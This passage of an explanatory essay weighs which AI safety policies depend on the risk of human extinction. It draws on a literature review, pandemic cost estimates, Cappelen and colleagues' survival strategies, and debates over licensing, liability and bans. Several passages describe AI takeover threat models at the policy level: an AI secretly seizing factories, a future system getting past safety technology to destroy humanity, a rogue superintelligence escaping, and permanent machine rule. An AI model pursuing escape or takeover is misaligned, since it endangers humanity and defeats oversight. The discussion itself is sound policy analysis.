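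Published research also shows little sign that concern about extinction has distracted researchers from practical work. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risks. The review does not cover work that companies and forum writers never submitted to journals, and extinction may come up more often in that work. Kasirzadeh still thinks dramatic warnings can do damage, because they may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations and lead lawmakers to suspect that the risks are science fiction.

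People who fear extinction object to grouping it with other AI harms under one term. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are different projects that need different names. If one term covers both, a government can claim to be working on AI safety while doing nothing about superintelligence.

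### Which policies depend on extinction

An essay in Breakthrough Journal concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. It notes that the warheads RAND thought too few to kill everyone could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. It also challenges the idea that an AI could secretly take over enough factories to overheat the planet, as RAND thought possible, but not enough to build more warheads. According to the essay, the necessary precautions will probably be less sweeping than either those predicting catastrophe or their critics suppose.

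Many precautions are worth their cost even if extinction is impossible. Normal Tech cites a 2019 report, written for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, that warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At that rate, the whole world would pay about $8–16 billion a year. If this halved a 1% yearly chance of such a pandemic, it would prevent an average of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths a year at between $20,000 and $64,000 each, far less than rich countries routinely spend to prevent a death. If AI makes engineered plagues more likely, the money would do even more good.

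Cappelen and colleagues attach a different strategy to each of their survival stories. The table shows how well each strategy holds up if AI can't cause extinction but could still cause lesser catastrophes.

| How humanity survives | Strategy | If extinction is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Prevent harmful malfunctions, misinformation and enfeeblement | Just as useful |
| Ban | Use accidents to win support for banning more powerful AI | Weaker, unless people could still lose control permanently |
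| Alignment | Improve alignment, treat AI systems as partners with rights, and expand into space to reduce competition for resources | Better alignment still useful, expansion into space much less so |
| Oversight | Build tools to detect and disable misaligned systems | Still useful |

Excluding extinction changes the advice about accidents most. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They say that anyone hoping for a ban may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards to licensing models in advance, because licensing prevents more accidents, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. If destroying a city were the worst AI could do,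 the accident itself would be what people were trying to prevent.

Testing and licensing before release make sense for recoverable catastrophes too. People can learn from disasters they survive, which might seem another reason to rely on payment after the event. But a company can't pay for a disaster that kills millions, so the threat of a lawsuit does little extra to deter the company from risking one. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, warns that losses from cyberattacks could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb.

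Other policies can go from helpful to dangerous if extinction is ruled out. Daalder wants governments to control AI as they control nuclear technology, and points out that they don't let private companies own nuclear weapons. Keeping the most powerful systems in a few closely guarded places would give a rogue superintelligence fewer chances to escape. But if the main danger is that a government or company will seize power, the same policy could make that easier. Lazar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 against industry leaders who had signed the statement on extinction, saying that the regulations those leaders proposed would further cement the leaders' power.

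The most burdensome policies, such as a worldwide ban lasting for decades, most need a grave threat to justify them. Homeland Security News Wire warns that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But letting companies build superintelligence also exposes everyone to a risk on the basis of a controversial belief, that the risk is small.

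The case for a ban doesn't depend only on the risk of extinction. Permanent rule by machines would leave people no chance to try again, even if everyone survived. Someone who has ruled out extinction would still need to show that a permanent loss of control is very unlikely, or that a ban would do more harm than it prevents, before dropping the case for a ban. Few measures depend on the risk of extinction in the strict sense. One is a colony on another planet whose only purpose is to keep the species alive if everyone on Earth dies.
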